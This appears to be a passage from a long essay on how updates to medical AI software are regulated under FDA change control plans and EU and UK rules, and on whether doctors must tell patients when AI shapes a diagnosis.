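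The update therefore does not improve results for every patient, and it may not improve them on average. Before the update, a doctor could correctly tell patients that a flagged scan means disease about half the time, but saying the same thing a month later, after the update, would mislead them.

### Predetermined change control plans

A maker ordinarily needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 the US Congress created an exception. The FDA may now authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device, and the maker may make the planned changes without applying again. Plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar on the agency's *Final Guidance* (2025).

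The FDA finished its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The current text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and the likely impact of the changes. The December 2024 text has the same three parts and explains each with invented examples. According to a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the reissued guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new submission. Both texts consist mostly of recommendations, although the law behind them is binding.

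The maker begins by listing its planned modifications. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable ones include:

- retraining on new data of the same kind to make the device more accurate
- accepting images from additional makes of scanner, or a limited set of new inputs such as the patient's age
- improving performance for a particular group within the population that the device already serves

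For each change, the maker should state whether people or software will make it, whether every copy of the device will receive it, and how often to expect updates. A plan could therefore cover a device that learns in use. The agency says it will consider such plans, but it regards automatic changes as more complex and suggests that makers set limits on them in advance.

Next, in the testing protocol, the maker explains how it will collect new data and keep the test data separate from the training data, and what results the new version must achieve. The maker should compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version, because a series of small, individually acceptable losses in performance could add up to a large one. If a version fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the old version in place. The protocol also covers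 how the maker will install updates, tell users about them and watch for problems afterwards.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients. The maker also considers how one change might affect another and what the combined effect of all the changes would be.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. After that, the maker must check whether each update is on the list and followed the protocol. If so, the maker documents the change in its own quality records and can release the new version without further permission.

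A plan cannot cover a change to the device's intended use. In one of the agency's examples, a company retrains software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and finds that it can also train the software to detect collapsed lungs. The company needs a new submission to add that function, even if it works just as well as the first. A change listed in the plan can also require a new submission. In the ventilator example, the maker must apply again because it has to judge the new version against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Departing from a plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

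Whether the update in the table above could be released under a plan would depend on the targets the maker and the FDA had agreed on. In the agency's example of shoulder ultrasound software, both sensitivity and specificity must improve, so the update would not qualify. In its summary of the feeding-tube plan, the FDA mentions only a rise in sensitivity. In a third example, the maker of a hospital monitor wants fewer false alarms, and sensitivity may fall by up to a set margin. The agency asks makers how they will check that a gain in one measure does not cause an unacceptable loss in another, but it gives no general figure for what is unacceptable. Doctors and patients have no say in an individual plan, even if they would have weighed missed cases and false alarms differently.

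Fibresolve, which reads chest CT scans for signs of a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a real device with a plan for changes after authorisation. The first version used the scan alone. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and a breathing measurement, or runs the first version if that measurement is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for the maker, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent, differences small enough to be due to chance.

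The two versions gave the same answer for 96.7 per cent of the patients and disagreed on ten. The published percentages imply that the new version was right about eight of the ten and the old version about the other two. The update was modest and probably beneficial, but it gave about two patients in 300 a worse answer than before. The plan would have allowed a larger loss of accuracy, since it required the maker to rule out a drop of ten percentage points in sensitivity or specificity. That is a generous margin for a device that detected fewer than half the cases in this group. The company had also tested the first version on the same 300 patients. This allows a clean comparison, but the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will avoid bias from what they have already learned about it.

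Plans also affect 510(k) clearance, which depends on a device's resemblance to an earlier device, called its predicate. If the predicate has a plan, the company must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### Whether "users" includes patients

The FDA recommends that the maker of a device with a plan for future changes state in the labelling that the plan exists and that updates may alter the device's performance, inputs or use. With each change, the maker should update the labelling to describe the change and the data behind it, and to summarise the device's current performance. It should also explain how it will inform users, for instance through a version history. If a hospital has a site-specific version, the labelling should reflect that.

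All this information is for "users", a word the FDA does not define in its December 2024 text. In its 2019 discussion paper, the agency said that users "may include either patients, healthcare professionals, or others". Someone who operates a device at home would plainly be a user.

For hospital software, however, the details of the 2024 text suggest that "users" does not include patients. The agency expects users to install updates and to interpret the device's output correctly. In another of its examples, a maker wants to offer patients a version of its skin-lesion software, which only health professionals have used until then. The agency treats this as a change with many new risks that needs a new submission, which would make little sense if patients were already users. In a list of questions for makers, it asks whether certain results will be available to "patients and users", as if these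 were separate groups. The guidance also cites the federal labelling rule for prescription devices, which requires the warnings to be adequate for licensed practitioners.

On the most reasonable reading, patients are users only when they operate the device or receive its output directly, so the woman with the chest scan was not a user. If her hospital's software had a plan, the radiology department should have received a description of last month's update, but the guidance does not recommend that the department pass it on. The agency does recommend that public summaries of a device describe its plan. If she knew the product's name, she could look up which changes the maker intended, but not when her hospital installed them.

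The guidance comes closer to her situation when it asks makers whether they will run old patient data through an updated model, and whether they have a plan to communicate results that differ in a clinically meaningful way. A hospital that did this might find that the new version flags a scan the old one cleared a month earlier, and could call the patient back. This would be valuable, and the hospital would tell patients about an update only when it mattered to them. But the agency offers the question as an example of what a maker might consider, so a maker can answer no.

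### Planned changes in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European rules on planned changes are in two places and do not yet match. Under the device regulation of 2017, an update to an AI device may count as a significant change. The maker must then go through a new conformity assessment, which for most AI devices involves an independent certifying organisation called a notified body. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost and paperwork often lead companies to sell devices whose AI model does not change. One author works for the device maker Philips, so the complaint comes partly from industry.

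The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, already lets a maker carry out changes without a new assessment if it defined them at the first assessment and documented them. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be, and its term for a change that triggers reassessment, "substantial modification", has no direct equivalent in the device regulation. A maker might therefore satisfy the AI Act and still need a new assessment under the device rules. The conflict became less pressing in July 2026, when lawmakers postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until August 2028.

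The European Commission's reform proposal of December 2025 would add predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to the device regulation. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but point out that a plan covers only the changes a maker can foresee. They find no provision in the proposal for diagnostic models that learn continuously, or for AI systems that consult a medical database and so may give different answers when the database changes.

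The UK's 2002 device regulations do not yet formally provide for PCCPs, although the MHRA supports them and published joint principles for them with the American and Canadian regulators in 2023. For now, whether an update needs reassessment depends largely on whether it is a "significant change". At the workshop in February 2026, the MHRA asked clinicians, companies and other participants to test a draft flowchart for deciding this. They first considered whether the device's intended purpose had changed, then changes to the product and the model, and then the likely impact. Most thought that extending a device from adults to children would be significant. They disagreed about whether extending a device to a new group would be significant if its stated purpose already covered "all patients".

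Participants also agreed that many small updates could together change a device's risks even if none was significant alone, and they were unsure when the device effectively becomes a new product. The MHRA published these as participants' views, not as its policy. Consent raises the same difficulty, because a patient might reasonably not care about any one of ten updates but still object to receiving the eleventh version after agreeing to the first.

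According to NHS guidance, forthcoming changes to the MHRA's rules are meant to introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the UK government, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, with a government response to follow. For now, an update that an American maker can release under its PCCP might need a new assessment before hospitals in Germany can use it, and perhaps before hospitals in Britain can.

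### How often devices change

The best count of updates, by Wu and colleagues, covers FDA records up to July 2023. They found 416 AI devices with 567 authorisations between them. They counted an authorisation as an update if the maker had named its own earlier AI device, of the same product type, as the predicate. By this measure, 101 devices had changed at least once, and the median time between an update and the previous authorisation was 17 months. Many devices were too new to have had time for an update, so the team also estimated the share of devices updated by a given age, at about 20 per cent within two years, 30 per cent within four and 35 per cent within seven.

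Makers reported retraining only six devices on new data, about 1.4 per cent within two years. For three of the six, the maker gave some idea of how much data it had used. The other three makers wrote little more than that they had trained the device on a larger database or added training data.

The 20 per cent figure is in one respect too high as a guide to how often a patient's reading might change, because most of the updates added functions or marketing claims. Makers added a new task to 55 devices. For example, software that found wrist fractures was extended to ankles and elbows, a change that a patient with a broken wrist would probably not notice. Changes to 37 devices were unrelated to the model, such as changes to the screen that doctors see, and some devices had more than one kind of change.

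The 1.4 per cent figure is probably too low. Twenty-two makers reported an improved algorithm without saying how they had improved it, and some of them may have retrained it. If all of them had, the share of retrained devices would rise to about 7 per cent. These records also omit changes too small to need a new submission, dataset shift, and a supplier's changes to an underlying model.

Wu and colleagues suggest that companies had stronger commercial reasons to add features than to retrain. New data and computing are expensive, and at the time nearly every retrained version needed a new submission. PCCPs remove some of the need for new submissions, so retraining may well have become more common since 2023. It has also become harder to count, because a maker that updates a device under a plan files no new submission. The change would appear in records of this kind only when the maker next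 applied for something else and summarised the updates made since its last submission. To learn how often the software that reads patients' scans changes, researchers would need the makers' version histories and the hospitals' records of what they installed and when.

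## The view that AI tools need no disclosure of their own

Whether patients should hear about an update depends partly on whether they should hear about the software at all. On one view they need not, because software that helps a doctor think is like any other aid to thinking. The doctor must still explain the risks of any treatment and must not lie if a patient asks how the doctor reached the advice, but using AI adds no further duty. If that is right, patients need not hear about most updates either.

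### The comparison with older aids

Computers have been giving doctors suggestions since the 1970s. Some programs read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and others sort patients into risk groups by fixed rules. Many doctors also consult UpToDate, an online reference work. Mello, Char and Xu (2025) observe in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* that doctors do not usually discuss these aids with patients, even though the aids affect treatment.

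Doctors do not describe the rest of their reasoning either. A recommendation may rest on a half-remembered lecture, the habits of colleagues during training, a recent journal article and the last thirty patients. Cohen thinks most patients would find it odd if a doctor recited all this, and he has no doubt that leaving it out is lawful. Patients who agree to an intervention also agree to the ordinary means of carrying it out. In 1993 a Pennsylvania court held that a doctor needed no special consent to use forceps in a delivery, because they were a tool for care the patient had already accepted.

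Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, makes a similar comparison from inside the National Health Service. A patient who gives a blood sample agrees to have it analysed, and nobody tells her whether a machine or a person will do the work. She can trust the result because the laboratory is accredited, its staff are licensed and its equipment is regulated. An anaesthetist can measure the heart's output during surgery with any of several systems that use different algorithms, and does not list them for the patient beforehand.

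On this view, doctors need not tell patients that nobody can fully explain how some AI systems reach their results. Doctors recommended aspirin for years without knowing how it worked, and did not think they had to say so. Cohen argues that a doctor needs good grounds for believing that a method works, which he calls "epistemic warrant", and that these grounds can be second-hand. Few doctors know the details of the trials behind the drugs they prescribe; they rely on the FDA's approval.

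Disclosure also has drawbacks. Patients would learn almost nothing from a line on a form noting that the doctor consulted machine learning, though including it would take almost no time. Explaining what the software contributed, and how far to trust it, could take up much of an appointment. Cohen adds that patients who hear too many warnings find it harder to pick out the serious ones.

### Hatherley's case against the disclosure thesis

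Joshua Hatherley gives the fullest philosophical defence of this view in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024). He rejects what he calls the "disclosure thesis", the claim that clinicians have an ethical duty to tell patients when they use machine learning. He accepts that telling patients might sometimes be wise or admirable, but denies that a clinician who stays silent does something wrong. His argument covers only locked devices that support a clinician's decision, not surgical robots or devices that go on learning.

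Hatherley finds four arguments for the thesis. One is that patients have a right to choose whether to accept substantial risks, and AI brings several. An attacker could alter an image in a way no human would notice so that the software misreads it. A model may perform badly in a new hospital or get worse over time. It may also work less well for some ethnic groups, and clinicians may miss its mistakes because they have stopped checking.

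Hatherley replies that people are more likely to use altered images for insurance fraud than to harm patients, and that simple detectors catch these images very reliably. He argues that if a model is unreliable, the hospital should restrict it or not use it, instead of asking patients to accept the danger. He adds that clinicians are biased too, and nobody expects them to warn patients about it. Some critics say that biased software is worse because clinicians defer to it. Hatherley answers that people, especially experts, also tend to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion.

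The reply about attacks is convincing for locked devices. The reply about reliability is less so, because it allows for only two kinds of risk: those too small to mention and those the hospital must remove before using the device. Many medical risks are neither. Spence could not have made spinal surgery perfectly safe, but the D.C. Circuit still required doctors to disclose a one per cent chance of paralysis. Pruski's discussion of surgical robots offers a better defence. He argues that a surgeon need not single out the robot in a prostate operation if it is about as safe as ordinary keyhole surgery. By the same reasoning, a patient has no complaint about risk if a radiologist with the software makes no more mistakes than one without it. The argument therefore depends on evidence about each device, and possibly each version.

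Hatherley's reply about bias is strongest when nobody knows how large the bias is. Once a maker has measured it, the doctor has specific information that applies to her patient, which she rarely has about her own prejudices. Cohen, who is generally sceptical of disclosure, imagines software that gives worse advice to African-American women because its makers trained it on too few of their mammograms. If the software still did better than the alternative, he thinks doctors might tell these patients about the weakness, but he doubts that anyone yet knows enough about such differences to word the warning well.

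The next argument comes from the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who claim that patients have a right to refuse the use of AI in their diagnosis, even as an aid. They base this on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as a few companies monopolising diagnosis. Patients cannot refuse what they do not know about, so a right to refuse AI would require disclosure.

Hatherley objects that patients have rational concerns about many things. Many Americans, for example, have worried about managed care, in which insurers control treatment to limit costs, but they have no right to be treated outside it. He adds that as makers build machine learning into X-ray and MRI machines, hospitals would have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who objected.

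This point about equipment defeats the broad right that Ploug and Holm propose, but it does not rule out a narrower one. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish a patient who wants AI kept out of her care from one who wants the hospital to provide a separate service without it. They think hospitals have no general duty to run such a service, and that patients' claims over the tools doctors reason with are "less clearly established" than their claims over their bodies. But they still want doctors to tell patients when a large language model materially contributes to their care. A patient who knows this can at least go elsewhere, which does not require the hospital to have a second scanner.

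The law also limits this view where no clinician is meaningfully involved. Under European data protection law, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Pruski concludes that a patient may have to consent explicitly before a system diagnoses her by itself, though he considers the rule excessive in the long run if regulators evaluate AI properly. The rule would matter for a product like IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. It would not cover the woman with the chest scan, because a radiologist read her images.

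### Whether the use of AI is material

The argument closest to the law of consent is that the use of AI is material information. Jessica Findley and colleagues consider a fact material if learning it would change the decisions of a substantial number of patients, and they expect the use of AI to meet that test.

Hatherley repeats Cohen's point that many other things influence a doctor's judgement, and then attacks Findley's test. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment if they learned that their doctor was gay, and the test would oblige the doctor to tell them. Hatherley also saw no evidence that people who distrust algorithms distrust doctors who use them. Even if they did, he argues, algorithm aversion is an irrational bias, so a reasonable patient would not act on it.

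The example of the gay doctor shows that counting patients' reactions cannot settle what doctors owe them. The argument from irrationality is weaker. Avoiding an algorithm is irrational if it performs better than the alternative, but a patient may have good reason to doubt that it does for people like her or on her hospital's scanner. She may also care which mistakes it makes, as a patient too frail for a biopsy would, without being averse to algorithms in general. Hatherley's claim that evidence is lacking may also need revising, since researchers have kept asking patients what they want to know.

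In a 2024 reply to Hatherley, Pruski accepts his conclusion but disputes his treatment of materiality. Hatherley relies on what a reasonable patient would want to know, but the second part of the *Montgomery* test also requires British doctors to consider what matters to the particular patient. Pruski describes patients who might refuse AI because they fear it will put people out of work, or because films have frightened them. He doubts that a reasonable person would count these worries as material risks, and notes that the judges were concerned with risks, so disliking AI is not enough. But he insists that doctors should respect the decisions of patients who hold such views, and that honesty may require a doctor to mention AI to a patient for whom it matters.

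Pruski acknowledges that a patient who does not suspect AI is involved will not raise it, so her doctor will not learn of any objection she has. He thinks doctors would be prudent, for now, to mention AI that contributes substantially to a diagnosis or treatment. He expects this need to disappear as AI becomes common and asking for a diagnosis without it comes to seem as strange as asking a laboratory to analyse blood by hand. His support for the view therefore rests partly on a prediction, and by his own reasoning a patient today may have a stronger claim to be told than a patient in ten years.

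### Autonomy and accountability

The last of the four arguments is that undisclosed AI interferes with patients' ability to make their own decisions. Software can contain value judgements. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to improve its quality. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under control, which can increase the risk that it falls too low. Choosing an alert threshold is also a value judgement. And if nobody can explain the software's output, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient why she has one diagnosis and not another.

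Hatherley answers that textbooks contain value judgements too, and that individual doctors have different thresholds for making a diagnosis. He considers the threat negligible as long as the clinician knows which values the system contains and discusses the options with the patient. He also points out that telling a patient about an opaque system does not make the system easier to explain.

He is right about opacity. His answer about values suits a cancer patient choosing between treatments with an oncologist, who can correct for the weight the software gives to longer life, but it suits a scan less well. The woman with the chest scan never discussed with the radiologist how many false alarms she would accept, so nothing in her care could have corrected a threshold that was wrong for her. She never discussed the radiologist's own threshold either, which suggests that her complaint is about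 how radiology departments work, with or without AI.

Hatherley also believes that mandatory disclosure could harm patients. Many of the worries behind the thesis are really about bad design or careless use. If doctors had to disclose their use of AI, then hospitals, makers and doctors could say, when something went wrong, that the patient had known. Disclosure might even make careless use seem acceptable. Pruski likewise warns against treating consent as a defence for substandard care.

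The danger is real, since the law firm Dechert told makers of breast implants that the patient checklist could help them defend their warnings. But a patient who agrees to the use of a device can still bring a separate legal claim over a careless reading. Not telling patients about AI can also protect hospitals and makers. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a review from August 2026, argues that patients who know AI contributed to a scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Hatherley argues well against using disclosure as a substitute for safe devices, but he gives no evidence that disclosure would weaken accountability where regulators and hospitals also do their jobs.

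### How American courts might decide

Cohen's 2020 article mainly concerns the law, and a doctor could have an ethical duty to disclose the use of AI without having a legal one. American states are split roughly evenly between the reasonable-patient test and the older test of what doctors customarily disclose. It isn't obvious under either test whether doctors must disclose AI use, so Cohen looks for analogies in three less common lines of consent cases.

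A Wisconsin patient became quadriplegic after surgery on a brain aneurysm. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the state's supreme court held that a reasonable person would have wanted to know how little experience the surgeon had with that operation. If AI lets an ordinary doctor perform like a specialist, a patient might similarly argue that the doctor is unqualified without it. Cohen considers this a weak basis for requiring disclosure of AI, because most courts have refused to require doctors to disclose their experience.

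Other cases concern substitute surgeons. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey patient said he had asked for Dr Pirozzi to remove his kidney stones, but two of Pirozzi's colleagues operated while he was off duty. The court held that the patient could sue all three doctors. More recently, Oklahoma's supreme court required consent before a surgeon lets someone who is not a doctor perform significant parts of an operation. Cohen finds these cases the most useful analogy for a patient, but only where doctors adopt the AI's recommendation more or less automatically. The analogy is weaker if the AI is one influence among several, and the cases are about surgery, where patients have more reason to expect a particular person.

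The remaining line of cases concerns doctors' financial interests. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without saying that he planned to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their medical judgement. Hospitals, by contrast, normally adopt AI to help patients. The comparison would be closer if a hospital chose software because it saved money, even though it made care slightly worse.

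Cohen concludes that doctors will usually break no consent law by saying nothing about AI. He thinks a patient would have a better chance of winning if:

- she asked how the doctor had reached the recommendation and the doctor misled her
- the AI effectively made the decision, or played a central part in it
- the hospital used AI designed to serve some other goal, such as lower costs, at the patient's expense
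- the doctor had no good grounds for believing that the AI reached good decisions

Even these cases would be hard to win, and the patient would still have to prove that the failure to disclose caused her injury. On the facts so far, none of the four seems to apply to the woman with the chest scan. She did not ask, and a radiologist looked at the images and overruled the software twice.

Little had changed five years later. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, described the case law as "limited" and said that consent doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases. Her exceptions, which resemble Cohen's, are when a patient asks directly and when AI is material to a decision about surgery or treatment. Cohen thanks her in his article for her comments on it, so her opinion may not be wholly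 independent. She also thinks there are strong ethical reasons for disclosure, and that a doctor should explain more when the AI has more influence.

European lawmakers have gone further than American courts. A November 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, reports that a 2025 Italian law requires disclosure whenever doctors use AI in a patient's care. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required that patients be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The review still holds that not every background algorithm needs its own signed consent form.

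American law could come to require disclosure of AI without a new statute. In states that judge disclosure by what doctors customarily tell patients, a doctor can lawfully leave AI unmentioned largely because most doctors do. But several US health systems have begun to mention AI in their consent forms for imaging, according to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*. If most hospitals did the same, a doctor who didn't mention it might no longer meet the legal standard.

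### When an update changes a familiar tool

The comparison with ordinary aids is most persuasive when the doctor knows the aid well. A cardiologist who has used the same ECG software for years learns which of its warnings to discount. Suppose the radiologist who read the woman's scan had learned over two years that the old version almost never missed a spot of a certain size, and so looked less closely where it marked nothing. That habit would have done little harm until last month. The new version did not mark the third spot, so the radiologist would have had no particular reason to look there.

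Hatherley could reply that the hospital failed the radiologist and that telling the patient would not have helped. He lists precautions that hospitals and makers can already take, including silent testing before anyone relies on the software, monitoring in use and set procedures for updates. Temsah and colleagues likewise want institutions to reassess performance after a material change to a model. This reply is partly convincing, because a patient told that the software changed last month could hardly judge whether to worry, while a radiologist told the same thing could go back to checking every part of the image.

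But the reply depends on somebody telling the radiologist about the update. Hatherley's answer about autonomy similarly requires the clinician to know which values the system contains, and a new threshold changes those values. If the hospital installs the update without telling the radiologist, the radiologist will mistake an unfamiliar tool for a familiar one.

Two American decisions that Cohen discusses suggest that unfamiliar equipment can matter to consent. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005), a dentist injured a patient while using unfamiliar equipment in an office that was not ready to open. A Connecticut appeals court held that a reasonable patient would have found these facts material in deciding whether to go to another dentist. *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012) concerned a badly injured child in Utah who needed constant ventilation while staff moved him to another floor for a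 CT scan. The hospital used a portable ventilator that was on site for a sales demonstration. It failed, and the child died shortly afterwards. The appeals court held that a hospital should have its own duty to obtain consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment.

Neither case is exactly like the scan. The ventilator was keeping the child alive, whereas a radiologist can still find what image-marking software missed. Cohen notes that the Utah decision has had little influence. Still, it places the duty on the institution that chose the equipment, and the hospital may know about an overnight update when the radiologist does not.

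The FDA's review gives a doctor less reassurance about a software update than about a drug. A doctor who cannot explain how aspirin works can rely on long experience with the same compound. If the maker released an update under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA did not review the test results first. Those results may be good grounds for trusting the software on average, but a radiologist cannot learn from them which habits formed with the earlier version are now unsafe.

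Pruski, writing about privacy, compares a device that learns within one hospital to a clinician gaining experience, and nobody expects doctors to tell patients what they learned last month. But experience seldom makes a doctor suddenly worse at cases she used to handle well, whereas retraining did this to the chest X-ray models that Wu and colleagues tested. A hospital that tells its radiologists what has changed, and lets them try the new version on old scans before relying on it, can fairly keep treating the software as an ordinary aid. If it does neither, its radiologists no longer have the knowledge that was supposed to make telling patients unnecessary.

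## The view that patients should be told when AI shapes a decision

Some writers think patients should be told about the software even if their radiologists know it well. Lee Rodriguez makes the legal case for this in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the Michigan Law Review. Rodriguez thinks patients have a right to know who or what made the judgement they are relying on, even when the reading is competent.

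### Who or what made the judgement

Rodriguez imagines a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan found no tumour. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm the doctor never mentioned had ruled out the cancer. She had believed that the doctor was reasoning on her behalf. According to Rodriguez, consent law rests on the same belief, that a diagnosis comes from a human mind which could in principle explain itself.

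In radiology that belief is becoming less accurate. AI systems rank scans by urgency, flag suspected abnormalities and supply a first impression, all of which guide where the radiologist looks. Rodriguez argues that software with this much influence can be a co-author of the diagnosis, and that its part in the judgement is a material fact under the reasonable-patient test in *Canterbury*. Rodriguez relies on three situations in which courts have cared who made a decision: when one surgeon replaces another, when trainees take part in care, and when a hospital sends a scan to an outside reader.

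Rodriguez proposes an "Algorithmic Disclosure Rule", under which doctors must acknowledge AI once it stops being a background tool and becomes a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Doctors would not have to explain how the software works, so they could comply in a sentence or two. The rule gives patients no veto over AI and does not require hospitals to keep a separate service staffed only by people, so Hatherley's objection about duplicate scanners does not apply.

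Of these analogies, the surgeon cases fit a scan least well. The patient in *Perna* said he had asked for a particular surgeon, but few patients choose their radiologist or know in advance who it will be. Cohen thinks such cases help a patient only where doctors adopt the AI's recommendation almost automatically. That may be true of the MRI in Rodriguez's example, but the radiologist who read the woman's chest scan overruled the software twice.

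Trainees are a better comparison, since a senior doctor checks and signs a junior doctor's work. But teaching hospitals commonly tell patients in general terms that trainees may take part in their care, and do not write to them whenever one trainee replaces another. If software is like a trainee, the hospital should mention AI to the woman but need not mention last month's update. The comparison is imperfect because a senior doctor knows when a new trainee has arrived, whereas a radiologist may not know about a new version of the software.

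The cases on outsourced readings are closest in subject. But an outside radiologist is a licensed doctor whom the patient can question or sue, so the patient's concern may be who is responsible for the reading. Responsibility stays with the hospital's own radiologist if she studies the images and signs the report, but it shifts in practice, if not in law, if she signs whatever the software produces.

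Materiality is also a difficulty, because under *Canterbury* it depends on the patient having a decision to make. A patient with no veto and no human-only alternative has little to decide, except whether to go elsewhere. Rodriguez answers that consent should protect "evaluative legitimacy", the patient's right to know what exercised authority over her care. This is appealing as ethics, because people often want to know who judged their case even when they cannot change the judgement, but it goes beyond what *Canterbury* requires by law.

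The law review article *Race in the Machine* makes a narrower argument, that obstetricians, and healthcare providers generally, should tell patients when they rely on AI that probably encodes racial inequities. This is closer to *Canterbury*, because the doctor would be warning of a risk, which is what the judges had in mind. But it gives doctors no reason to mention software that works equally well for everyone.

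*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a qualitative study, answers the comparison with older aids by listing several ways in which AI differs from asking a colleague or consulting a standard tool. AI often cannot explain its output, and the evidence that it helps patients is inconsistent. It usually prompts the clinician to act instead of only supplying information, and it nearly always appears without the clinician asking for it. These differences are real, but some older aids share them. An ECG machine, for example, prints its interpretation whether or not the cardiologist wants one. The most persuasive difference is the inconsistent evidence of benefit, which would matter less for a device with good trials behind it.

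Rodriguez's rule bases the duty to disclose on the software's role, which is important for a device that changes. Suppose an update lets software that used to mark spots draft the whole report, or clear normal scans before a radiologist sees them. The software now participates more, and the rule could require disclosure for the first time. If an update instead makes the software miss more small cancers without changing its role, the duty stays the same. A patient who knew that AI had helped would have received everything the rule requires, although the second update could harm her more than the first.

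### Sorting tools by risk and choice

Mello and colleagues think hospitals should decide tool by tool whether to tell patients about AI. They cite surveys in which most American adults said they wanted to know about AI in their care. But according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they warn that disclosing every tool is impractical, could overwhelm patients and could erode their trust.

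Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary, sets out their framework. A hospital considers the risk that a tool could cause physical harm, and the patient's opportunity to do something with the information. To judge the risk, it asks how likely the tool's errors are to get past the people checking them, and how severe the resulting harm could be. Patients can use the information in two ways: by opting out, or by behaving differently. Someone who knows that AI drafted an email from her clinic, for example, may be more likely to question an odd statement in it. The hospital then chooses among three responses:

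- ask for consent if both the risk and the patient's opportunity to act are high
- give notice if only one of them is high
- do neither if both are low

The risk from the software that marked the woman's scan depends heavily on how the radiologist uses it. If the software fails to mark a cancer and nobody else sees it, the patient may lose months of treatment, so the possible harm is severe. A radiologist who studies the whole image before looking at the marks will catch many of these misses, and the remaining risk may be low, but one who has come to skip unmarked areas will catch fewer. Ankolekar (2026) describes a study in which wrong AI suggestions pulled radiologists reading mammograms towards the wrong diagnosis, regardless of their experience.

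The woman could have done little with the information. If the hospital runs the software on every scan, she cannot opt out, though she might ask for a second reading. Under the framework, the hospital should then say nothing if its radiologists check the software's output carefully, and notify her if they rely on it. It should ask for her consent only if the risk is high and it could offer a reading without AI. This is awkward because the hospital can avoid having to ask for consent by not offering such a reading.

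In principle, the framework handles updates better than Rodriguez's rule. Mello and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight may fail because of heavy workloads, automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) or "users' unfamiliarity with a tool's weaknesses". After an update, everyone is unfamiliar with the new version's weaknesses. The same software might therefore need no disclosure before an update, notice for a few months after it, and none again once the radiologists had learned what the new version misses. A hospital would need to reassess the tool with each version, because if it had assessed the tool only at purchase, it would continue to tell patients nothing after an update.

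The Stanford commentary questions whether hospitals can make such assessments. It cites a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation in which only 8 per cent of healthcare organisations were "very confident" that they could identify new AI risks, and little more than half had a formal approval process for AI. A hospital without good data on errors has a reason to put tools in the group that needs no disclosure, because that takes no work.

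The commentary also finds two tensions in the framework. Mello and colleagues rely on human checking to keep risk low, while conceding that it often fails. They also worry that patients already have too much information, yet hope that a daughter who knows AI wrote a summary of her mother's nursing care will check it for mistakes. They partly answer the first objection by asking hospitals to estimate how well the checking works rather than assume it does. The second is harder to answer for scans, because most patients could not recognise an error in one even if they looked.

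### Devices that diagnose without a clinician

Mello and colleagues limited their framework to tools with human oversight because "use of autonomous AI in health care is rare." In January 2026, a few months after their article appeared, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions by itself. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and doctors check the agent's decisions at first. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. Mello has since described the pilot as likely to become one of the first large deployments of autonomous AI in medicine. While the Utah agent only renews prescriptions, the eye-screening device IDx-DR already makes a diagnosis without a clinician.

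Extending the framework to such a device suggests that patients should be asked for consent, because both factors are high. No clinician reads the images, so nobody is likely to catch a mistake before the patient receives the result. If the device misses serious eye disease, the patient may lose sight that treatment could have saved. A patient who is told about the device can also ask an eye doctor to examine her instead, if she can reach and afford one. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It proposes disclosure for low-risk systems, informed consent with a right to refuse for high-risk ones, and an intermediate step called assent. A device that diagnoses alone would probably fall in the high-risk group, unless its errors were trivial.

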